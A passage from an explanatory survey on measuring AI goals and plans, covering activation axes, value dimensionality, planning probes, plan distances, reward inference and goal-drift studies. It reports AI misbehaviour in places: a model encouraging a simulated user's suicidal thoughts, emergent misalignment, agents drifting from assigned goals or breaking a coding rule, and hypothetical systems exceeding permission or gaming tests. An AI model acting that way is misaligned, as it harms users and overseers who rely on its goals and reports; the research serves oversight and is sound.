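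For their experiments, they defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly, as the model's average activations when it behaves normally minus its average activations over all the roles. They recommend this over the first component because PCA may not put the same direction first in another model. In their three models, the two directions were less than 45 degrees apart at the middle layer.

Pushing activations away from the assistant's end of the axis made models more willing to claim to be someone else, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted away from that end on their own in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B came to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced this harm. Across the tests, this technique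 reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

This is strong evidence that an axis found in a model's activations can be readable and affect behaviour. But this axis measures whether the model is acting like an assistant, and two assistants can have different goals. A model that completes its work politely but aims to get high test scores by any means might be at the same end of the axis as one that wants to help.

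### Reward models with several scores

The reward models that developers use in training usually give each reply a single score. Some instead score named attributes, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and combine the scores using weights, as in the example of the thirsty animal's water and fruit. As in that example, no choice of weights can represent an attribute that nobody listed.

Other reward models use attributes found with PCA. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* describes a method that subtracts the vector for a rejected reply from the vector for the preferred one, and runs PCA on many such differences. Each component serves as a small reward model, and developers can combine them to suit a particular user without further training. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* quotes the paper as reporting that, among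 the top 100 of 2,048 components, most of the best-performing ones came before the fortieth. The components have no labels, so people still have to work out what each one rewards.

### How many axes are enough

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values must depend on few dimensions if an AI system is to learn them. Its author suggests that evolution supplied these by routing human motivation through a small number of simple channels in the brain. The argument uses a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations a system needs in order to learn a goal that is a weighted sum of *k* features:

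m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

Here ε is the error allowed, δ is the chance of failure and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 20 billion demonstrations for a goal with 1,000 features and about 120 million for one with 10. These numbers are sufficient, as a footnote in the post says, but a better method might need far fewer. The formula therefore cannot show that complex values are unlearnable, although the post concludes that learning a goal with 1,000 features would be hopeless. The author also says that the post is based on a few hours' work and expresses little confidence in its numbers.

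A commenter cited *emergent misalignment* as further evidence that values have few dimensions. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Researchers can often control this effect with one or a few directions in the model's activations.

Another commenter objected that goodness isn't simple just because a model has a single direction for it. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number means something only to a system that already has the concept.

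The first commenter accepted that the direction does not itself describe goodness, but guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how people judge actions. The first component would be a general direction for goodness, and later ones would cover subtler disagreements.

The opposite view is that human value is complex and fragile. In the essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever. Mazeika and colleagues mention another classic example, in which an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat.

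The two sides are partly discussing different things. PCA measures how many ways members of a sample differ, and that number may well be small. Yudkowsky is talking about everything a mind needs to have human values, including what all humans share. If everybody gets bored, boredom contributes no variance, but a machine built without it could still go badly wrong.

A difference that appears in the sample can still contribute very little variance. Suppose researchers score 1,000 AI systems on ten ordinary traits, each with a variance of 1, and on willingness to poison a water supply. If 999 systems score 0 on willingness to poison and one scores 10, the variance of that trait is only about 0.1. If the traits are uncorrelated, the ten ordinary ones then explain 99% of the total variance. A researcher who kept enough components to explain 95% would discard the only axis that identifies the system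 willing to poison the water. A correlation misses the medical assistant with one overrated treatment among 101 for the same reason.

The percentages also depend on the units. If the researchers counted a point of willingness to poison ten times as much as a point on any other trait, the variance of that willingness would rise a hundredfold, to about 10, and make up half the total. The number of components needed to explain most of the variance therefore depends on a prior judgement of how much each trait matters.

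Some evidence from language models suggests that variance is a poor guide to importance. *Alignment is Localized*, also quoted in the forum post, reports that four components with about 15% of the variance were enough to reproduce nearly the full effect of training a model on human preferences. This supports the view that a few directions can control a lot of behaviour. It also means that a researcher who chose components only by the variance they explained could have missed these four.

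Khan and colleagues tested directly whether a few axes predict the rest. They grouped countries by all six of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups using only some of the dimensions. When they used few dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for people's answers and for models answering as people from those countries. The forum post instead proposes asking people to compare pairs of options and measuring how quickly their answers become predictable. According to the post, if values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should level off after about 150 comparisons. But this test could miss boredom or poison if no comparison involved it.

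### Rotating the axes

Even if researchers agreed on the number of axes, distances could not tell them which axes to use. Take the four models scored for honesty and caution. We can describe them instead by their positions along the two diagonals, measured from the average:

| Model's honesty and caution | Position along the two diagonals |
| --- | --- |
| (8, 8) | (4.24, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (−4.24, 0) |
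| (6, 4) | (0, 1.41) |
| (4, 6) | (0, −1.41) |

The distance between the models at (8, 8) and (6, 4) is √(2² + 4²) = √20, or about 4.47. Measured along the diagonals, it is √(4.24² + 1.41²), which is also about 4.47. The distance between every other pair stays the same too, just as turning a sheet of paper doesn't change how far apart the dots on it are. A rotation multiplies each vector by a matrix *R* for which *RᵀR* is the identity matrix, so the squared length of any difference *d* is unchanged: (*Rd*)ᵀ(*Rd*) = *dᵀRᵀRd* = *dᵀd*.

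A complete and accurate table of straight-line distances between goals would therefore fit the axes "honesty and caution" and "conscientiousness and boldness" equally well, along with any rotation between them. PCA picks the axes along which the data vary most, but those axes may not be the most meaningful ones. If two components have equal variance, PCA can't determine their directions, and if their variances are close, a small change in the sample can rotate them substantially. This may be one reason why Lu and colleagues' models agreed on the first component but not on the third.

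Some other distances depend on the axes. If we add up the absolute differences along each axis, the models at (6, 4) and (4, 6) are 4 apart when the axes are honesty and caution, but 2.83 apart when the axes are the diagonals. These distances don't show which axes are right either, because someone has to choose the axes before calculating the distance.

Steering can show that a direction affects what a model does, which distances cannot show. But looking for directions that change one trait at a time doesn't settle which axes are meaningful, because the result depends on which traits the researcher uses to describe the model. If the traits are honesty and caution, pushing the model along the honesty axis changes only its honesty, while pushing it along a diagonal changes both traits. If they are conscientiousness and boldness, each diagonal changes one trait and the honesty axis changes both.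 Honesty is the better axis for a developer who has promised customers an honest system, but because of that promise, not because of the steering data.

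## Reading and comparing plans

A plan is harder to write as a vector than a goal, because its steps are ordered and may depend on what happens along the way. Recording only which steps a plan contains leaves out their order, and ten different steps can go in more than three million orders. If an agent's plan also checks something at ten points and does one of two things each time, it covers up to 1,024 courses of events, most of which will never happen. When a planner passes a controller a series of intermediate goals as vectors, each goal is a point in the goal space and the plan is a path through those points.

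One plan can serve many goals. Two people may take the same train, one to get to the airport and the other to get to work. The researcher Nicky Pochinkov gives the example of a robot that walks a mile north every day. If it starts 500 miles from the North Pole, it will get there in 500 days whether or not that is its goal. Someone who searched its program for the goal "reach the North Pole" might find only an instruction to walk north.

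### How a model plans

Pochinkov has proposed seven axes for describing how language models plan. The questions below apply them to a model writing a travel guide.

| Axis | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Does the model represent the next word, the next paragraph or the whole guide? |
| Specificity | Does it have a vague theme or a detailed outline? |
| Options considered | Does it have one city in mind or several? |
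| Dependence between steps | Must it settle on a city before it can pick a hotel? |
| Implicit or explicit | Does it follow a familiar pattern, or choose words now to meet a later constraint? |
| Written or internal | Is the outline on the page or only in the activations? |
| Consistency | Does it settle the plan once or reconsider at every step? |

These axes describe how a model plans but don't capture the content of the plan. A model organising a surprise party and one organising a burglary would have the same position on every axis if both looked a week ahead, weighed up three dates, kept the details unwritten and stuck to their decision. The axes are more useful for comparing experiments, because studies of "planning" often measure different things.

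### A plan laid out on a grid

The clearest example of a plan stored as numbers comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a small network plans its moves in this game.

The network has grids that the researchers call *path channels*, each with one number per square of the board. Each channel stands for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel is high on the next two. With one channel per direction, this plan on a 10 × 10 board would be represented by 400 numbers,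 and a person could interpret every one of them.

In this encoding, a single set of grids could not show which box goes first when two boxes cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network handles this with extra channels for long-term moves. When the first box has passed, the second box's move shifts from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

The network builds a route by extending it forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. If two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

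Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network uses these channels by erasing the information the channels had stored from earlier moments. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's move in 86% of attempts. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its move in 53% of attempts, compared with 21% for earlier researchers' probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

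Even a perfect reading of this plan would miss part of what the network tends to bring about. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training and usually prefers shorter routes, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent favors short routes because their two ends meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, whose choice of move depended in part on specific later moves. Board games suit this kind of research because researchers know in advance that a plan will consist of moves between squares, whereas a language model's plans could be about anything.

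### Planned words

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead, even though it produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They gave the model a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had broken the model's activations down into *features*, components that each ideally respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

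When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose words that led up to "habit" instead. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. One couplet about moonlight had ended with a peaceful night, but with the "green" feature it ended with a meadow. In the carrot poem, this kind of edit worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

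*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that finding a future word in a model's activations is not enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. The paper therefore sets two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

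Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models tested, the one with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) wrote "an" in more than 80% of cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made models worse at choosing "an". When models had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five often corrected the mistake.

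In rhyming couplets, however, when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme only about 40% of the time. Even then, the rest of the line did not lead up to it. A model steered towards the new rhyme was about as likely to produce it after the original line as after the line it had written while steered. The 14-billion-parameter model mostly began its second line without much planning and retrieved the rhyme from the first line as it neared the end, though it sometimes planned short phrases, such as "in the night".

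Larger models may plan further ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measured how much better probes could predict a couplet's rhyme from the line break than from the first word of the next line. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. So the lack of backward planning in a 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the largest systems.

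Several findings make a common space of plans look difficult. The location of a plan can vary between models of similar size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for different tasks within one model, and suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal. The features they found also seem to represent a word in general, whether or not the model is planning to say it. An active "accountant" feature could mean that the model is about to write the word or that it has just read it.

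### Routes that a model doesn't take

An agent may also represent options that it never uses. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find a path between two numbered points, given only a list of links. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy. For example, a model could get from 1 to 2 either through 11 and 8 or through 17 and 13.

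The researchers compressed the model's activations into short codes and calculated the *mutual information* between these codes and each route, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0 if the code and the route are unrelated, and 1 bit if you can always tell from the code which of two equally likely routes the model will take.

When the model solved a short puzzle, its activations before it wrote anything had 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't use as about the decoy. On longer puzzles the ratio was 1.45. These figures are for models trained with standard next-token prediction. A record of only the chosen steps would miss this information about the unused route.

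The activations carried information further ahead in some tasks than in others. In an artificial language with mostly local rules, the information about the model's later choices fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the short path puzzles, the activations contained more information about the second stop than about the first, which could mean that the model worked backwards from the goal.

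Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution that mutual information does not measure planning directly. The activations could contain information about a route that the model never evaluated as an option. The method also gives only averages over many puzzles, so a developer could not use it to read the plan behind a particular answer.

### From words to paragraphs

An AI system's plan to deceive someone would probably take more than one line of text, so researchers have also looked for plans that span longer passages. A team at the research programme AI Safety Camp began by testing whether a model's activations reveal the genre of a passage. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, the team (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over each passage and trained simple probes to sort the passages into categories such as narrative, instructions and code.

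The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98 on texts written by a version of Mistral and 0.71 on texts from the web. A perfect F1 score is 1, and the score falls when a probe misses members of a category or wrongly includes others. The same kinds of probes did worse when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. The researchers took this as evidence that the trained model represents genre, but they described the gap as surprisingly small and suspected that their probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

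A random network can do well on this task because it still turns different words into different numbers. Passages full of curly brackets are usually code, so a probe can classify them correctly even if the network has learned nothing about programming. The probes also classified text that the model was reading, so even a perfect score would not have shown what the model was going to write.

The team then took a more direct approach, training several kinds of model to predict activations up to 20 tokens ahead from those for the first 100 tokens of a text. The results were disappointing because the predictions changed little from text to text. Using sentence embeddings instead of activations produced only a weak match between the predicted and actual continuations.

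Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, had more success with paragraphs. They use a looser definition of planning than Hanna and Ameisen, under which a model plans a paragraph if its activations contain information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They acknowledge that their probes, like others, could miss a plan or indicate one that the model does not have.

Their simpler method copies the activations at a paragraph break into the same model with an otherwise blank prompt, and lets the model continue. A second method learns to translate the activations into an embedding of the coming paragraph, which another network turns into text. The researchers compared the results with the paragraph that the model, Llama-3.2-3B, had written. The average cosine similarity was 0.43 for the copying method and 0.55 for the translation method. A blank prompt scored 0.20,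 and a prompt with the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. The activations at the break were therefore about as informative as the next five tokens.

Most of this information concerned the subject. The translation method produced text in at least a related field 76% of the time, but matched the original in moderate detail only 3% of the time. When the model was given the whole preceding text and wrote the paragraph again, it matched the original that closely 79% of the time. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole answer from its starting point recovered little beyond the general subject.

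The timing also suggests that the model plans only a short way ahead. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and applied the copying method at each token near the break between them. The decoded text's average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The prompt had specified both topics, but the model seemed to represent little about the second one until it was time to write about it.

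If larger systems work the same way, developers may have no complete plan to read at the start of a task, so they would have to take many readings during it.

### Three distances that disagree

It isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two plans, even when both are written out in full. One option is *edit distance*, the smallest number of steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other. Another is to turn both plans into embeddings and compute their cosine similarity. A third is to predict what would happen if an agent carried out each plan, and compare the outcomes.

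Suppose someone asks an assistant to clear a camera's memory card without losing the photos. The desired plan is to copy the photos to a disk, check the copies and redo any bad ones, then delete the originals. Consider three alternatives:

- *Hasty*: copy the photos, then delete the originals.
- *Backwards*: delete the originals, check the copies, then copy the photos.
- *Postal*: send the card to a storage firm, wait for confirmation, then collect the empty card.

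One simple embedding gives each kind of step its own coordinate and averages the steps in a plan. We assume that copying fails one time in ten, that checking catches every failure, and that the storage firm never loses anything. Then the desired plan always preserves the photos.

| Plan | Edits from the desired plan | Embedding similarity | Chance that the photos survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
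| Hasty | 1 | 0.82 | 90% |
| Backwards | 2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Postal | 3 | 0.00 | 100% |

Each measure picks a different plan as the closest. The hasty plan is one edit away from the desired plan. The backwards plan has the same embedding as the desired plan, because averaging discards the order of the steps, but it destroys all the photos. The postal plan has the same outcome as the desired plan but shares none of its steps.

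Edit distance can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* how the Sokoban agent often walks in circles before it pushes a box. It appears to have learned this in training because circling gives the network more time to compute. Each of these steps would add to the edit distance between two solutions, even if the boxes followed the same routes in both.

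A modern text embedding would do better than the simple average, since it would capture some of the order and the relation between storing photos and copying them. But the *ParaScopes* results suggest caution, because a method that relied on embeddings recovered the subject of a paragraph far more often than its details. For the photos, the most important detail is the order of two steps.

Comparing outcomes avoids these problems, but it requires reliable predictions. If an assistant wrongly believed that the camera keeps deleted photos in a recycle bin, a developer who used its predictions would judge the backwards plan harmless. Outcomes also leave out the means unless someone includes them in the description. If the comparison covers only the photos and the card, the distance between buying a disk and stealing one would be zero.

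Whether to compare steps or outcomes depends on the purpose of the comparison. A safety inspector who wants to know whether a system skips its checks should compare steps, because the hasty plan's outcome will look fine nine times out of ten. Someone who only wants the photos back should compare outcomes.

### Plans as sets of continuations

Another approach is to represent a text by everything that might follow it. Liu, Trager and colleagues, in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, do this for sentences. They treat a sentence's meaning, for a given language model, as the scores the model assigns to all possible continuations. A continuation's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. The distance between sentences *u* and *v* is

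d(*u*, *v*) = E |ln M*ᵤ*(*t*) − ln M*ᵥ*(*t*)|

where M*ᵤ*(*t*) is the score of continuation *t* after *u*, and E is an average over continuations, half of them sampled after *u* and half after *v*. If one continuation scores 0.4 after *u* and 0.2 after *v*, the difference in logarithms is 0.69. If another scores 0.3 after both, the difference is 0. With only these two continuations in the sample, the distance is about 0.35.

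In effect, every continuation is an axis, just as every outcome was an axis for the travellers' goals. There are infinitely many continuations, but Liu and colleagues found that sampling 10 to 20 per sentence was enough to approximate the distances.

This representation can also capture one-way relations such as implication. "A man sliced a bottle with a sword" implies "a man sliced a bottle", but not the reverse. Straight-line distance cannot show which sentence implies the other because it is the same in both directions. For two sentences *u* and *v*, Liu and colleagues take the lower of the two scores for each continuation, then check which sentence's scores are closer to these minimums. If the scores for *v* are closer, they conclude that *u* implies *v*. Intuitively, whatever follows from the general statement also follows from the specific one.

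Liu and colleagues developed the method for sentences, but one-way relations matter for plans too. Suppose an operator approves three actions for a server that has crashed: restart it, restore a backup or call an engineer. One AI system would only restart the server or call an engineer. Another would do any of the three approved actions, but might also wipe the disk. If each plan is treated as a set of actions, both systems' plans differ from the approved one by a single action, so counting differences puts them equally far from it. A test of whether the approved set contains each system's set is needed to show that only the first system stays within its permission.

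Sampling is a weakness here, as it was for the medical assistant's treatments. If the second system wiped the disk in one run out of a thousand, a sample of 20 continuations would miss it about 98% of the time.

A set of continuations can include branches that an agent has not yet had to use, but only if someone asks about them. The pole-seeking robot and the one that simply walks north have the same continuations until a tester thinks to add a wall to a simulation.

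## Whether a model has a definite goal, and in whose concepts

A tester can tell the robot that seeks the pole from the one that just walks north by putting a wall in the way. But some ambiguities about goals can't be resolved by any behavioural test. Measuring the distance between a model's goal and the desired one assumes that the model has a single goal, and that it represents that goal with the same concepts that the people checking it use.

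### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000 and pointed out that many reward functions make any given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but the chosen reward may not be the agent's real goal.

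In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward function from unlimited data. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If a commuter always takes the train instead of the bus, the train must be better, but we can't tell by how much. If the commuter takes the train 88% of the time, and the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its value, the train must be worth 2 units more than the bus, because e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

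If the observer knows how error-prone such an agent is, the agent's policy determines its reward function apart from potential shaping and differences in how the reward depends on chance. Neither affects STARC distances, so any two reward functions that still fit the policy are at a distance of zero.

However, this holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. With a fair coin, the robot that earns 10 for heads and nothing for tails behaves like the one that earns 5 either way. If the coin is replaced by one that lands heads nine times in ten, the first robot earns an average of 9 per toss and the second still earns 5, so only the second would leave for a job that pays 7. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fits everything observed in the old one can give that action any average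 reward. Watching the agent in several environments reduces the problem.

### Wanting the opposite and planning badly

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Suppose a care robot always gives its patient the right medicine on time. At least three pairs fit:

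- It wants the patient to be well and picks the best action for that goal.
- It wants the patient to be ill and picks the worst action for that goal.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

All three predict the same action in every situation, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Yet the goals in the first two are opposites, so the EPIC distance between them is the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

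Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The fixed routine is among the shortest explanations because it needs little more than a description of the robot's behaviour, which every other explanation must also generate. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. The argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language.

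Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the goal or the planner that cannot be learned from behaviour. They were writing about machines that infer people's preferences, but the argument applies equally to people inferring a machine's preferences.

Their result does not cover evidence from inside the machine, because they assume that the observer knows the policy but not the mechanism behind it. If developers found that the robot scores each action by its effect on the patient and picks the one with the highest score, they could rule out the fixed routine. They could still describe the same computation as picking the action with the lowest negated score. This ambiguity is harmless if they record the goal and the planner together. Recording the goal vector alone would be dangerous if they later gave the robot a more powerful planner, because maximising the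 negated scores would harm the patient.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

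In their example, a mouse starts midway between two spots, one of which has cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each success rate, the researchers find the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and competence. For a single choice, this policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and a higher β makes it pursue the goal more reliably.

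The policy that best predicts this mouse has β = ln 2. It gives the cheese a weight of 2 and the empty spot a weight of 0.5, so it picks the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

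Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any positive or negative number, does not change MEG. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that a user could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Without that correction, MEG shows that the cheese matters to the mouse but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

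If a system's goal is unknown, a computer can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG and treat it as a candidate for the goal. This candidate may be narrower than the goal the system was optimising. In one experiment, an agent on a grid followed the best policy for a reward available at any of several squares. Because it went to the nearest ones, it also looked strongly directed towards a utility function that valued only the nearest squares.

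The method can also fail to distinguish means from ends. Suppose a student's work can affect her graduation only through her exam results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the student appears at least as strongly directed towards the results as towards graduating. This helps an observer who can't wait years for evidence, but it may be hard to tell a system that seeks money only to build a hospital from one that seeks money for its own sake.

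MEG also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Every policy that never chooses at random is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so computing a chatbot's MEG with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. If the researchers leave out the outcome a system is directed towards, its score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. The calculation also requires running various policies in the environment, which may be impractical outside simulations.

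### Whether there is a fact to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes from choices like these that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and its path through one maze fits all three. Someone has to choose how specifically to describe the goal, just as someone had to decide whether the travellers' mountain holiday was one outcome or two.

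The paper also considers two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. When each mouse's decision influences the other's, the causal diagrams behind MEG contain loops and the calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

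According to the paper, looking inside a system does not settle the matter either, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and probes did no better than chance at identifying the task from a network's weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because running the networks on some examples would tell them apart. The weights must therefore contain the answer, even though these probes did not find it.

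A harder case is a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing in its head represents cheese, but it reliably gets cheese in a maze where only cheese is yellow. On this view, its goal lies partly in its surroundings.

The usual reply is that a measure can predict behaviour well enough to be useful even if it doesn't reveal a hidden fact. The paper largely accepts this, provided people state their assumptions and use the measure only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

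The dispute still affects what a distance means. If "seeks cheese" and "seeks yellow things" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well but lie at different distances from the desired goal, the distance partly reflects the observer's choice of description. A maze with white cheese and yellow soap would show which of these two descriptions is right, but no maze would distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid cheese and always picks its worst option. Developers can discard descriptions that fail to predict behaviour in new situations, but they should report the range of distances from the desired goal across the descriptions that remain.

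### Goals that vary with the prompt

A language model's apparent goals can change with its instructions, the character it plays and the conversation so far, so Zhang and colleagues represented each model's values as a cloud of points. A developer who compares such a cloud with a target has to decide whether to report the average distance, the largest distance, or how often the model is too far away.

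The average may describe a goal that the model never pursues. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated fund that could buy either profitable stocks or stocks with low emissions. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) from profit to low emissions. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. If a model pursued profit in half its runs and low emissions in the other half, its average position would be midway between the two goals, even though it pursued no such mixture in any run.

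The largest distance also needs careful interpretation because it depends as much on the range of prompts as on the model, and someone can prompt a model to play almost any villain. A bank might reasonably ignore how its chatbot behaves when the bank's own staff tell it to act as a pirate, but not how it behaves after a customer has argued with it for an hour.

### Measurements of goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) designed the simulated fund to measure it. They gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit, then sent it news and emails that pushed it towards the competing goal. They measured the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, both with and without this pressure. The drift score is the share without pressure minus the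 share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

All four models tested, which dated from 2024, drifted to some extent. With only an instruction to maximise profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The drift was significantly smaller when they were told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions.

Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. The goal an agent pursues can therefore depend on what a different agent did before it.

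The score doesn't show why an agent departed from its goal. In one version of the test, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini followed its goal much better once the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings, so it may have misunderstood the earlier instruction rather than adopted another goal.

A fixed goal can also look like drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, then showed them code comments supporting the other value. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini broke it more often as the work went on, and in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. When the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed, the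 model rarely broke the rule.

The researchers suggest that some models hold values such as security and privacy more strongly than the values that compete with them. If so, the agent's goal may not have changed. It may always have cared more about security than about the rule, and the comments may have changed only its beliefs, by convincing it that the danger was real. One way to check would be to remove the comments and see whether the agent goes back to following the rule. The study covered only three pairs of values in small codebases, with ten runs of each condition. One of its three models, Grok Code Fast 1, instead drifted away from privacy.

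Recent surveys show that these measurements are still unsettled. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes goal drift from a decline in accuracy, and describes how compressing an agent's record of its earlier work can cause drift. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), goal drift still has no general criterion, and the proposed measures are early and not standardised. For example, evaluators can't yet reliably tell whether a military planning agent has changed its priorities in response to new intelligence, as it should, or is pursuing the wrong interpretation of its orders.

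### When a system's concepts change

Even a stable goal becomes hard to locate if the system changes the concepts that define it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. We can write its utility function as (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its four numbers no longer cover every state, so the agent needs a way to translate its goal.

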